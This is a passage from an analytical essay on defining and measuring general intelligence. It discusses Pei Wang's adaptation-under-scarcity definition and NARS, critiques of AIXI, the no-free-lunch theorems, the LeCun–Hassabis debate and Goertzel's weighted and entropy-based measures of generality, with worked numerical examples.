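- Ampliative: the receptionist draws conclusions that the facts don't guarantee, for instance that a guest with a suitcase at five in the morning probably needs a taxi. A database that returns only what follows logically from its entries cannot do this.
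- Self-organised: after a month the taxi firm's number is next to the phone and the receptionist has forgotten the fax number. This excludes a filing system that keeps the same layout however people use it.

The last two are more about how a system adapts than what it lacks, and Wang's later versions cover them by requiring the system to learn from its own experience.

By openness, Wang means that anyone may tell the system anything or ask it to do anything, as long as the input is in a form the system can recognise. A receptionist who speaks no Finnish can't answer a question in Finnish, and every machine has similar limits. If a new task is beyond the system's skills, it should still handle the task reasonably.

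Wang's term "insufficient" is also stricter than "limited". The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already argued that people reason with limited time and information, an idea he called bounded rationality, and Wang acknowledges Simon's influence. But a limited system can still have enough knowledge and resources for every problem it accepts. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but that is enough because it shows an error when a number is too long. Wang's conditions don't allow a system to reject problems in this way.

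For Wang, knowledge and resources are insufficient if they fall short when the system starts on a task, before it knows what will work, so solving the problem doesn't show that they were sufficient. He also applies the condition to the system's situation as a whole rather than to each task. The receptionist knows how to hand over a key, and an intelligent system may have many routine tasks like that, which don't call for intelligence.

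### Why an intelligent system can fail

For Wang, a system adapts when it uses its past experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to spend its limited resources. The attempt counts as adaptation even if the result is bad. For example, a commuter might notice that the 8:10 bus has come at 8:15 every day for a month, and start leaving home five minutes later. The next day a new driver arrives on time and the commuter misses the bus. The change was still adaptive, because everything the commuter had seen supported it.

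A change counts as adaptation only if it fits the system's experience. A commuter who left earlier after a month of late buses would be acting against the evidence, even if they caught a punctual bus by luck. Legg and Hutter also avoid rewarding luck, but they do so by averaging over many possible environments, which requires weights for those environments. Wang looks only at the system's own history, so he doesn't need weights, but his approach doesn't produce a numerical score. In 2006 he suggested judging a system's intelligence by the scope and speed of its adaptation, without saying how to combine the two.

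He was much clearer about why not to use a fixed set of problems, such as an IQ test. Such a test measures what a system can already do, and Wang was interested in what it can learn to do. In people the two are fairly well correlated, because babies start with similar abilities, so those who solve problems better at a given age have usually learned better. In machines they need not be correlated, since a programmer who knows the test can write a program that passes it and does nothing else.

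The opposite of intelligence in this sense is a fixed ability, which Wang calls "instinct" in animals and "computation" in computers. A fixed ability can easily be better than learning in a world that never changes, because it is simpler and requires fewer resources. In a world without any regularity, neither is of use. Learning is useful only when the world changes slowly enough for past experience to be some guide. The definition also separates learning from evolution. An intelligent system changes during its lifetime in response to its experience, while genetic mutations occur regardless of experience and are then kept or lost.

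Psychologists have come close to both halves of the definition. Jean Piaget called intelligence a highly developed form of mental adaptation, and a textbook by Medin and Ross explains much of intelligent behaviour as strategies for coping with too little information and too many possibilities. But most psychological definitions don't mention this shortage. Wang attributes this to psychologists comparing people with one another. All people are short of time and knowledge, so mentioning the shortage wouldn't distinguish one person from another, but it does make a difference when the comparison includes computers.

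### One step in NARS

Wang built NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to work under these conditions. "Non-axiomatic" means that it treats every belief about the world as possibly wrong. It records how much evidence it has for each belief, because it can't derive new truths from given ones as an ordinary logic does.

In Wang's logic, the evidence for a belief gives it two numbers. If *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the part in favour, then

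frequency *f* = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  confidence *c* = *w* / (*w* + 1)

Frequency shows which way the evidence points, and confidence shows how much of it there is. Confidence gets closer to 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, since new evidence can always come in. (The 1 in the formula is a setting, and a larger number would make the system more cautious.)

Suppose NARS has two beliefs, that Rex is a terrier and that Rex is noisy, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Its induction rule combines them into a new belief that terriers are noisy. One dog provides at most one unit of evidence. Because neither premise is certain, the rule multiplies their confidences and counts Rex as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a unit. The new belief has a frequency of 1, since the only evidence is favourable, but a confidence of 0.81 / 1.81, or about 0.45.

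If the system meets more terriers, it repeats the step for each and adds up the evidence:

| Terriers met so far | Total evidence | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex, noisy | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| A second one, also noisy | 1.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| A third one, quiet | 2.43 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The quiet dog lowers the frequency and raises the confidence. A single probability of 0.67 would look the same after three dogs as after three thousand, which is one reason Wang does not use ordinary probabilities. But a statistician can also record the amount of evidence, by assigning a probability to each possible rate, so this reason isn't decisive. Wang's other reason is that a system with limited time can't keep all its beliefs consistent, as probability theory requires. It can only reduce the conflicts it finds.

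The rest of the design determines which step NARS takes next. The same facts about Rex also support, equally weakly, the belief that noisy animals are terriers, and each new belief can combine with many others, so NARS could never follow up every combination. It gives each task a priority that depends on experience and spends more processing time on tasks with higher priority. If three tasks have priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first gets roughly six steps out of ten until the priorities change. NARS prioritizes beliefs in a similar way and eventually forgets those it rarely uses. It gives the best answer it has found so far and may replace it later.

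If someone asks NARS the same question twice, it may reach different answers by different routes because its memory has changed in between. According to Wang, the competition for resources produces attention and forgetting without anyone programming them separately. He says it also produces several of the reasoning errors that psychologists have found in people.

NARS starts with inference rules, a way of managing memory, and almost no knowledge of any subject. Wang therefore advises against using it for tasks that already have an efficient program. This follows from his definition, but it also makes the definition hard to test, because a system expected to do worse than the best existing program at every established task can't be judged the way a chess program is, by whether it wins. Wang also doesn't think NARS is the only way to meet the definition, so a failure of NARS would not refute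 it.

### Whether AIXI is intelligent

Hutter's AIXI weighs every computable environment against its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter described it as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", a phrase Wang quotes in his online introduction, but by Wang's definition AIXI has no intelligence.

AIXI learns from everything that happens, so the two men don't disagree about learning. But AIXI has unlimited computing power, no time passes while it calculates, and it never has to leave a possibility out. Wang argues that people don't usually regard examining every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem, and that this is basically what AIXI does. AIXItl, the bounded variant, doesn't satisfy him either. It is finite, but its exhaustive search has the same time limit in every cycle, whether the problem is urgent or trivial.

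Wang's important objection to AIXI is the one about resources. He also objects that an agent in AIXI's world can affect only its rewards, not its environment, but this seems mistaken. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the rule that determines what happens next is fixed, but what happens can depend on everything the agent has done. An agent can burn down its house, for example, and no longer have one afterwards.

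Legg and Hutter objected to including a limit on resources in a definition of intelligence, calling it "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, they argued, the definition doesn't need to say so. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent just because they had so much computing power. They also argued that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

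The objection that Wang's condition is superfluous doesn't quite work, because he requires a system to manage its shortage of knowledge and resources, and most real programs don't. A calculator is as finite as a receptionist, for example, but does nothing about it. Wang never proposed dividing intelligence by brain size, so the rat, though a good argument against doing that, doesn't count against him. The hypothetical super-computer is a harder case for him. He has to say that a machine that could answer any question by brute force would have no use for intelligence, while many people would say it was more intelligent than anyone.

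Wang points out that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. This only partly supports his view. It shows that speed matters when comparing people, but nobody would think a student who got every answer right on an untimed exam was unintelligent.

In their 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel looked for a compromise that would let each side keep its definition. They still defined intelligence as achieving complex goals, but introduced the term "efficient intelligence" for achieving them with severely limited resources. In their example, a system that scores 500 on some scale of intelligence but needs 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but less efficiently intelligent. By these terms, AIXI can be supremely intelligent even though it is hopelessly inefficient.

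This compromise is sensible as vocabulary, and it separates two things engineers want to know, but it is less clear how to measure the second. Dividing points by machines gives the large system 0.1 and the small one 100, but a trivial program that scored 1 point on a thousandth of a machine would get 1,000 and beat both. Goertzel later worked out a formula that takes resources into account. Wang would still disagree, because the compromise treats scarcity only as something to weigh against a system's achievements, whereas he thinks scarcity is the reason for having intelligence at all.

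In 2019 he was conciliatory. He described Legg and Hutter's definition as different from his own and many others, but he didn't call it wrong, and he admired its exactness and simplicity. He thought it did worse at matching ordinary usage and guiding research. The point about guiding research is probably his best, because AIXI never ignores anything, while anyone building a machine has to decide what it should ignore.

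### Ten times the memory

Even if scarcity is essential to intelligence, more hardware need not make a system less intelligent, because it may barely reduce the scarcity. Suppose a system plans delivery rounds by storing every possible order of stops, and the 362,880 orders of nine stops just fill its memory. Ten stops have 3,628,800 orders, so adding one stop needs ten times the memory. Adding an eleventh would need eleven times as much again.

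This is why Wang did not expect better hardware to change the situation much. It makes many previously unsolvable problems easy, but a system that is open to new tasks will always meet others for which it lacks the knowledge or the time. If NARS had ten times the memory, it would forget less and have more beliefs to draw on, but it would still have to choose among them. Under Wang's definition, the extra memory would make NARS more intelligent only if it helped the system adapt faster or to a wider range of things, which seems likely.

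The result is different for a system that will never get more than ten stops. The upgrade gives it everything it needs, so a table can then do the job perfectly. Wang would accept that the job no longer requires intelligence. The system doesn't become unintelligent, because his definition is about the capacity to learn, and if the system had that before the upgrade, it presumably still does. But its designer could now remove the learning without affecting how well it does the job.

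Under Wang's definition, an open system stays intelligent, and perhaps becomes more so, however many times its memory grows tenfold. Oddly, it would have no intelligence at all if its memory and speed were unlimited. Legg and Hutter's measure has no such drop. Wang can correctly reply that no real system will ever have unlimited memory and speed, but then it is hard to see why either side should care so much whether AIXI counts as intelligent.

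Wang further concluded in 2019 that no "superintelligence" could be beyond human comprehension. He reasoned that if intelligence consists in following certain principles, a machine with far more hardware may solve problems that people can't, but it will follow the same principles, which people will already understand. This conclusion goes too far, because a programmer can understand exactly how a chess program searches and still not know why it prefers a particular move, let alone be able to beat it.

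### The commentaries of 2020

In March 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's article in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The commentators included Legg and several well-known researchers from outside the AGI community. Many of their objections concerned matters Wang had already discussed in the article, where some of his answers are stronger than others.

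The friendliest response came from a collaborator of Wang's who also co-edited the issue. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, called the definition "the most important one proposed to date" but found "adaptation" too loose, since species adapt by evolving and even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He proposed adding that the adaptation is "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or someone else can freely impose conditions on it, such as washing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Wang's definition already excludes both counterexamples, because his text rules out evolution and sand doesn't really process information. But Wang leaves the reader to infer that a system open to any task should also accept conditions on how it does the task. Thórisson's addition makes this explicit, though the phrase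 is ugly.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, fairly objects that Wang's definition fails his own requirement of exactness, because "insufficient knowledge and resources" makes sense only after two and a half pages of explanation. Wang had conceded that no definition of intelligence can be completely formal, because the concept has to apply to things in the world, and that even formal definitions need interpretation. Legg and Hutter's formula is an example, since it depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Wang's definition still leaves many choices open, compared with one in theirs.

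Stone worried more that a narrow definition could be used to exclude people from the field, and he preferred a "big tent" with many working definitions. Wang had written that no working definition is the correct one and that researchers may use the name "AI" as they choose. But Wang also thought that the different definitions had created separate fields that shared a name only for historical reasons, and Stone thought this went too far.

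Another criticism concerns Wang's distinction between intelligence and computation. Wang holds that NARS follows no algorithm for solving a type of problem, although each of its steps is an algorithm. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, replies that AI researchers have used heuristics from the beginning, and that a heuristic is itself an algorithm for a slightly different problem, whose answer is good enough for the original. He also questions whether anyone ever claimed that a single algorithm must do everything. Wang's distinction survives in a weaker form. NARS has no fixed procedure for planning a journey, say, and what it does depends on everything that has happened to it. Over its whole lifetime, though, it is a program that turns a history of inputs into outputs, like any other program. Intelligence would then be a particular way of using computation rather than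 an alternative to it.

Rapaport also reports a remark by his colleague Daniel Schlegel about the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once a computer can do it. Schlegel points out that Wang's definition would have the same flaw without the word "capacity", because an action would stop being intelligent as soon as the system had mastered it and no longer needed to adapt. Thórisson, by contrast, thinks the definition explains the effect, since the programs people stop calling intelligent were ordinary software all along. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), which takes it as an axiom that anything intelligent can learn, gives a similar explanation. When people look back at a solved problem, they find that the developers solved it, not the machine. These views are compatible if intelligence is judged in the system and not in the single act, just as a pianist doesn't become less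 intelligent while playing a piece she has mastered.

Some commentators wanted to restore success to the definition. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, adopts the view of McCarthy, one of AI's founders, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton adds that whether something has a goal depends partly on how an observer looks at it. Someone who uses a thermostat may see it as trying to keep the room warm. This makes a definition based on goals less objective than it seems, though "adapting" also takes some interpretation.

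Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that coping with scarcity is a key sign of intelligence but described two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might miss. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and tracking its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does one difficult thing superbly but copes badly with everything else, like a brilliant composer who can't reliably get dressed or find food. They added that most people in modern societies are a little like this, since few of us could build a shelter or treat an injury without help.

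The bee is the easier case for Wang. He would call its ability to read polarised light instinct, because that ability evolved. But a bee has to learn the landmarks around its own hive, and that is adaptation in exactly his sense. Crosby and Shevlin also imagine an expert with plentiful knowledge and resources in every domain. This expert has the capacity Wang means if it acquired them by learning, but if somebody built them in, he would deny that it is intelligent, however well it performs. In that case he and his critics are simply using the word "intelligent" differently.

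The composer is a harder case for Wang's definition. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge and counts as intelligent. But if the degree of intelligence depends on the scope and speed of adaptation, the composer should rank below an ordinary person who can cook and find a flat but writes no music. Few people would agree with that ranking. Crosby and Shevlin would give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve. That would require explaining which tasks are difficult and why, and Wang had turned to adaptation partly because he saw no good way to do this.

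## Why no real system is general about everything, and how to measure partial generality

The AGI researchers thought every mind is better at some kinds of problems than others, and Crosby and Shevlin's composer, who writes symphonies but can't reliably get dressed, is an extreme case. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general". Evolution prepared people for seeing, moving and dealing with one another. They can solve many other problems in principle, but only by slow and cumbersome methods such as mathematics and programming. Most people, for instance, estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is about a familiar social situation.

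### The argument from limited resources

This might be just a fact about people. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), give a reason to expect it of any real system. With the steps that they leave implicit filled in, the argument is:

1. A system that did as well as possible with every computable goal in every computable environment would need unlimited computation, as AIXI does.
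2. Physics limits how much information a system can process with a given amount of space, time and energy.
3. So every real system will learn some things too slowly for the learning to be of any use.
4. What it learns slowly depends on how it is built, so every real intelligence is biased towards some goals and environments.

They conclude that a totally general intelligence is a fiction, though perhaps a useful mathematical one. They point out that people are much better at reasoning in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen, and that most are better at seduction than at factoring large numbers.

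Physics sets a limit that is hard to dispute. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits and has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Even a small AIXItl would have to try 10³⁰¹ programs in every cycle, which is far more than the total number of those operations.

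If anything, the argument understates the limits on generality, because even unlimited computation would not bring success everywhere. Hibbard, like Leike and Hutter after him, describes an environment designed to defeat AIXI, which has the best average performance but can't do well in every case.

The step from slowness to bias is less secure. Suppose a lock has 1,000 combinations, and a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. A thief who starts with popular numbers such as 123 and 777 opens some locks quickly and others very late. A thief who tries the combinations in random order, without repeats, needs 500.5 tries on average whatever the combination is. So a system with limited resources can be unbiased, but this second thief is no better than chance at any lock. The first thief has the same average if all combinations are equally common, and does better only because people choose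 some numbers more often. The conclusion should therefore be that, at least for problems of this kind, any limited system that is good at something is biased.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every optimisation algorithm performs equally well as long as it never tries the same option twice. This is the best known of the "no free lunch" theorems. People often cite it as proof that general intelligence is impossible, so its assumptions matter.

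Bill Hibbard adapted the no-free-lunch theorem to agents that act, first in a two-page paper at the 2009 AGI conference and then in a journal article, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011). He replaced the infinitely many environments in Legg and Hutter's formula with finite machines. Each machine has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of state and action. Hibbard assumed that an environment never returns to an earlier state and that all machines with the same number of states have the same weight. He proved that under these conditions every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5, even one that chooses its actions at random.

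The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with one that gives 0 for that action and is otherwise identical. The agent can be in that state only once, so it can't tell the two environments apart before it gets there, and it behaves the same in both. Whatever the agent does at any step, then, it gets a reward of 1 in as many environments as it gets 0.

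A small example shows how this affects learning. Suppose an agent visits two rooms and presses one of two buttons in each. Each of the four buttons gives a reward of either 1 or 0, so there are 16 possible environments. One agent always presses the left button. A second agent, the learner, presses left in the first room. In the second room, it presses left again if it got a reward of 1 in the first, and right otherwise.

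| How the second room compares with the first | Environments | Always left: average per press | Learner: average per press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons pay the same as before | 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Both buttons pay the opposite | 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| One button changes and the other doesn't | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All environments | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

What the learner gains when the rooms are alike, it loses when they are opposites.

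The theorem proves that learning has no advantage if all environments count equally. Hibbard concludes that equal weights describe a situation in which the past provides no information about the future. The actual world is not like that. He also concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one way to do this. The theorem therefore doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible. If the actual world is full of regularities, one learner may do well across a very wide range of it, and averaging over all conceivable worlds can't determine how wide that range is.

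The theorem's other condition is that no state ever recurs. This doesn't rule out trying things again, which is how people mostly learn, because a "state" here is the condition of the whole environment. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets this condition because, by the second law of thermodynamics, something irreversible is always happening somewhere. The theorem is so remote from ordinary life because of the equal weights, not because of this condition.

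Unequal weights can also cause problems. In the same work, Hibbard constructs a reference machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces an environment of his choice and every other working program must begin with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half and all the others together have almost none, so an agent's score is roughly half its reward in that environment. Seven years later, Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI appear unintelligent. Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments should count for more. He argued that short programs are better when they are answers, but that the programs in an intelligence test are questions, and longer ones are harder. He included this argument although his reviewers discouraged it.

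### Four meanings of "general"

If no system can be good at everything, the "general" in AGI has to mean something less. Wang, in the version of his online introduction that he updated in February 2026, separates four meanings:

- The system can solve all problems. Only critics of AGI research read the word this way.
- It can solve all the problems that people can solve. This is the common meaning now, and it makes large language models look like the right path. Critics object that it takes people as the measure of everything and looks only at behaviour. Turing had already considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought it a strong one, but saw no need to worry about it if a machine could pass his imitation game.
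- It can solve all computable problems. This is roughly why people count AIXI as an AGI. The meaning is exact but unrealistic.
- It can try to solve any problem that someone can represent to it. This is Wang's own reading, and NARS is his example. He admits that others find it vague, and that it leads to systems whose behaviour and abilities are unlike a person's.

The four senses of generality differ in what they require of a system that is asked whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A system that solves all problems would have to do so anyway. One that solves all human-solvable problems needs to be right only in the cases that people can work out. One that solves all computable problems does not have to answer the general question, because it isn't computable. A system that is general in Wang's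 sense has to accept the question and make a reasonable attempt with what it knows, but it may fail.

Wang's reading fits the argument from limited resources best, since it restricts the problems very little and doesn't promise results. Its weakness is that trying requires so little that even a program that replies "I don't know" to everything has, in a way, tried. Wang can exclude that program because his definition of intelligence requires a system to draw on its experience and adapt, but the meaning of "general" alone doesn't exclude it.

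Wang and Goertzel's 2007 formulation, the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", is stronger. Taken literally, no finite system can meet it, because the proper experience for some problems might take longer than the universe will last. It is safer to read it as a statement about design, that the builders haven't ruled out any domain in advance.

### Whether general intelligence exists

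The chapter with that formula also answered the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In 2007 the objection came largely from psychology, where many researchers doubt that the g factor corresponds to anything in the brain. According to *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018), Wang and Goertzel quickly dismissed any connection between this debate and AI. They held that AI projects are interested in the psychological description of human intelligence only in a weak sense, so whether g is real doesn't matter to those projects.

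Serpico and Frixione think this was premature. Some AGI projects try to reproduce the mechanisms of the human mind and not just its behaviour, and those projects ought to care whether people have a general mechanism. The statistical g is reasonably well established and accounts for about 40% of the variance in test scores. But researchers looking for a matching property of the brain have linked g to working memory, processing speed and brain size, among other things, and often couldn't replicate the findings. The correlations between test scores may not need a common cause. In a model by Van der Maas and colleagues, separate abilities help one another to develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics lesson, so the two scores rise together. Serpico and Frixione conclude that a single general-purpose mechanism of the kind Wang proposed may be the wrong strategy.

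They have a point about strategy, at least for projects that copy people. But if abilities do develop together in this way, the result is still a person who copes with many kinds of problem. The model is about where human breadth comes from, not how much of it there is. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that correlated abilities don't show that people are generally intelligent across all domains. People with computers, or organised into societies, come closer to that than individuals do, although institutions have blind spots of their own. The essay suggests that all these particular failings may be symptoms of one problem, which is that it is very hard to make intelligence general.

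The objection came up again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. People are terrible at chess, he said, because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

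Pennachin and Goertzel had written nearly the same thing about people in the founding book of the field, but they kept the word "general". In an earlier statement, discussed in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun denied that there is such a thing as AGI but expected machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. One reader there found this puzzling, since most people would call such a machine an AGI. Another replied to LeCun that people can learn anything, but not everything, which is probably the best short statement of what the AGI researchers meant.

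Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning, which is the lesson usually drawn from the no-free-lunch theorems. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and AI foundation models as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

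This argument proves very little. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody thinks that makes it a general intelligence, because somebody has to find the right program first. Real systems also lack the time and memory the argument requires. Hassabis made a better argument in his reply about chess. He found it amazing that people invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are evidence that the brain can succeed far outside the conditions that shaped it. LeCun could reply that this list contains only problems people managed to notice and solve, and that nobody knows how many others they missed. But this would count only against unlimited generality, which Hassabis didn't claim.

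In 2026 LeCun then suggested that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he cited a paraphrase of Piaget in support. The idea is close to Wang's. A system could have this ability in few domains or in many, and once both sides accept degrees of generality, they need a way to measure them.

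### Weighting goals and environments by how likely they are

In a talk, Goertzel (2007) had complained that there was distressingly little research on systems between the narrow and the totally general. He thought they were harder to build than narrow systems, and harder to treat mathematically than totally general ones. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed three measures for them. The one he called pragmatic general intelligence is, in the notation of Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*,

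Π(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *τ*(|*T*|) × *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*)

where the sum runs over all environments *μ*, goals *g* and time intervals *T*. The terms are:

- *V* is the total reward that the agent *π* can expect while it pursues the goal during the interval. A goal is a rule that turns a history of events into rewards, and the agent receives it as an input. Legg and Hutter had made the goal part of the environment. Here one agent can get different goals in the same environment.
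- *ν* is the weight of the environment. It can be the environment's simplicity, as in the older formula, or simply how likely the agent is to find itself there.
- *γ* is the weight of the goal in that environment. Catching a fish is a likely goal at a lake and an unlikely one in an office.
- *τ* is 1 if it makes sense to judge this goal over an interval of this length, and 0 otherwise. For growing tomatoes, a summer gets 1 and an afternoon gets 0.

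Suppose a household robot spends 70% of its time in the kitchen and 30% in the garden. In the kitchen its goal is to make tea 80% of the time, at which it scores 0.9, and otherwise to clean the oven, at which it scores 0.5. In the garden it only waters the plants, and scores 0.2. If each goal has one suitable interval, the robot's pragmatic general intelligence is

0.7 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.634

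If its owners move to a house with a large garden and the two percentages swap, the same robot scores only 0.386. Goertzel intended the score to depend on the situations a system meets, because he wanted a measure that suits people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with some specialisation.

The formula has a technical flaw. Because *τ* is always 0 or 1, a goal's full weight is counted once for every suitable interval. If 30 lengths of time would all be reasonable for judging tomatoes, tomatoes count 30 times, and different starting dates multiply this further. Goertzel calls the result an expected performance and restricts it to cases where the sum converges, but an expectation needs weights that add up to 1. Dividing *τ* by the number of suitable intervals would fix this whenever that number is finite.

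### Dividing by effort

Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, formalizes the "efficient intelligence" that he and Pennachin had described informally. It combines time, memory and energy into a single quantity *Q*. The sum now also runs over all values of *Q*, and each term is multiplied by *η*(*Q*)/*Q*, where *η*(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses that amount of resources on the goal. If an agent always uses the same amount, its reward is divided by that amount.

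Programs that use very little effort and achieve almost nothing can therefore still beat good ones. A less obvious problem arises when effort varies. Suppose an agent always achieves its goal, for a reward of 1, and always uses 100 units of effort. It scores 1/100, or 0.01. A second agent is the same except that it first tosses a coin and gives up after one unit if the coin lands heads. Its expected reward is 0.5, and its average of 1/*Q* is (1 + 0.01)/2, or 0.505. The formula multiplies these two numbers, so the second agent scores about 0.25. By this measure it is about 25 times as intelligent as the first, although it achieves its goal only half as often.

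This happens because the formula averages reward and effort separately, which gives low-effort failures a share of the credit for high-effort successes. If we instead calculate the reward per unit of effort for each attempt and then average the results, the second agent scores 0.005, which is half the first agent's score, as it should be.

In 2021 Goertzel also mentioned that the division can be avoided by treating low use of time, memory and energy as goals alongside the others. One system is then clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, but it prevents a system from making up for poor results by using few resources. By then he thought of goal achievement as only one aspect of intelligence, and suggested that early AGI systems should pursue several objectives at once, including "joy", "growth" and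 "choice". He defined joy as patterns that persist and growth as new patterns that appear, so both apply to far more than minds.

### Breadth as an entropy

Both of these measures are averages, and an average can't tell a specialist from a generalist. Take four equally likely contexts, a context being a combination of an environment, a goal and an interval. A system that scores 1 in one context and 0 in the other three has an average of 0.25, and so does a system that scores 0.25 in each. Goertzel's third measure, intellectual breadth, separates them as follows:

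1. For each context, take the system's score divided by the effort it used.
2. Multiply this by the weight of the context.
3. Divide each result by the total of all the results, to get shares *p* that add up to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, *H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*. A share of zero adds nothing.

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. If every context requires one unit of effort, the specialist has a single share of 1, and its breadth is 0 bits. The generalist has four shares of a quarter, each contributing ¼ × 2 = 0.5, so its breadth is 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the number of contexts the system effectively covers, which is one for the specialist and four for the generalist.

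| System | Scores in the four contexts | Average | Breadth in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Even generalist | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Uneven generalist | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.36 |
| Feeble generalist | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Even generalist after mastering one context | 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.66 |

The feeble generalist has the highest possible breadth but is almost useless. Goertzel accepts this because he regards breadth as largely independent of ability, so anyone who uses the measure has to report both numbers. The bottom row is more worrying because that system's breadth fell when it became excellent at one thing, even though it lost no ability elsewhere. The measure reflects how evenly ability is spread, so a person who took up chess and became a grandmaster would count as less general than before.

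Dividing by effort has a large effect here too. Someone who gets a perfect score in all four contexts, but needs one unit of effort in the first and 100 in each of the others, has a breadth of only 0.24 bits. This agrees well with Pennachin and Goertzel's remark that human intelligence is general in principle but slow outside its specialities. A measure of what people can eventually manage would have to leave effort out.

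The measure also depends on how finely someone divides the contexts. If the specialist plays chess, listing white and black as separate contexts raises its breadth from 0 bits to 1. With 1,024 equally likely starting positions as separate contexts, a program that plays them all equally well and does nothing else has a breadth of 10 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on how similar the contexts are, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Goertzel presented his measure as "allowing a rigorous distinction" between general and narrow AI. That seems too strong, because the result depends on the list of contexts, and the measure is continuous, with no set cutoff between the two.

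One can compare systems without weights. *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of definitions, calls system A more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and more. A task includes the means of doing it as well as the purpose, so learning faster or using less energy also counts. This ordering is hard to argue with where it applies, but it seldom does. A person and a pocket calculator can't be ranked, because each can do something the other can't. If scores come in degrees, one also has to choose a pass mark. The even generalist in the table ranks above the specialist if the pass mark is 0.2, because it completes the specialist's task and three more, but ranks below the specialist if the pass mark is 0.5, because it then completes nothing.

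### Who chooses the weights

Goertzel's formulas work with any weights, so a developer who put all the weight on chess could truthfully report that Deep Blue had very high pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel and Monroe admit that such results always depend on who defines the measure of complexity. They write that the choice hardly matters for very large objects, but that intelligence in the real world deals with medium-sized ones. They add that much of intelligence may be finding the right language to describe reality. If a measure fixes that language beforehand, the system being measured doesn't have to find it, and its remaining task is closer to calculation.

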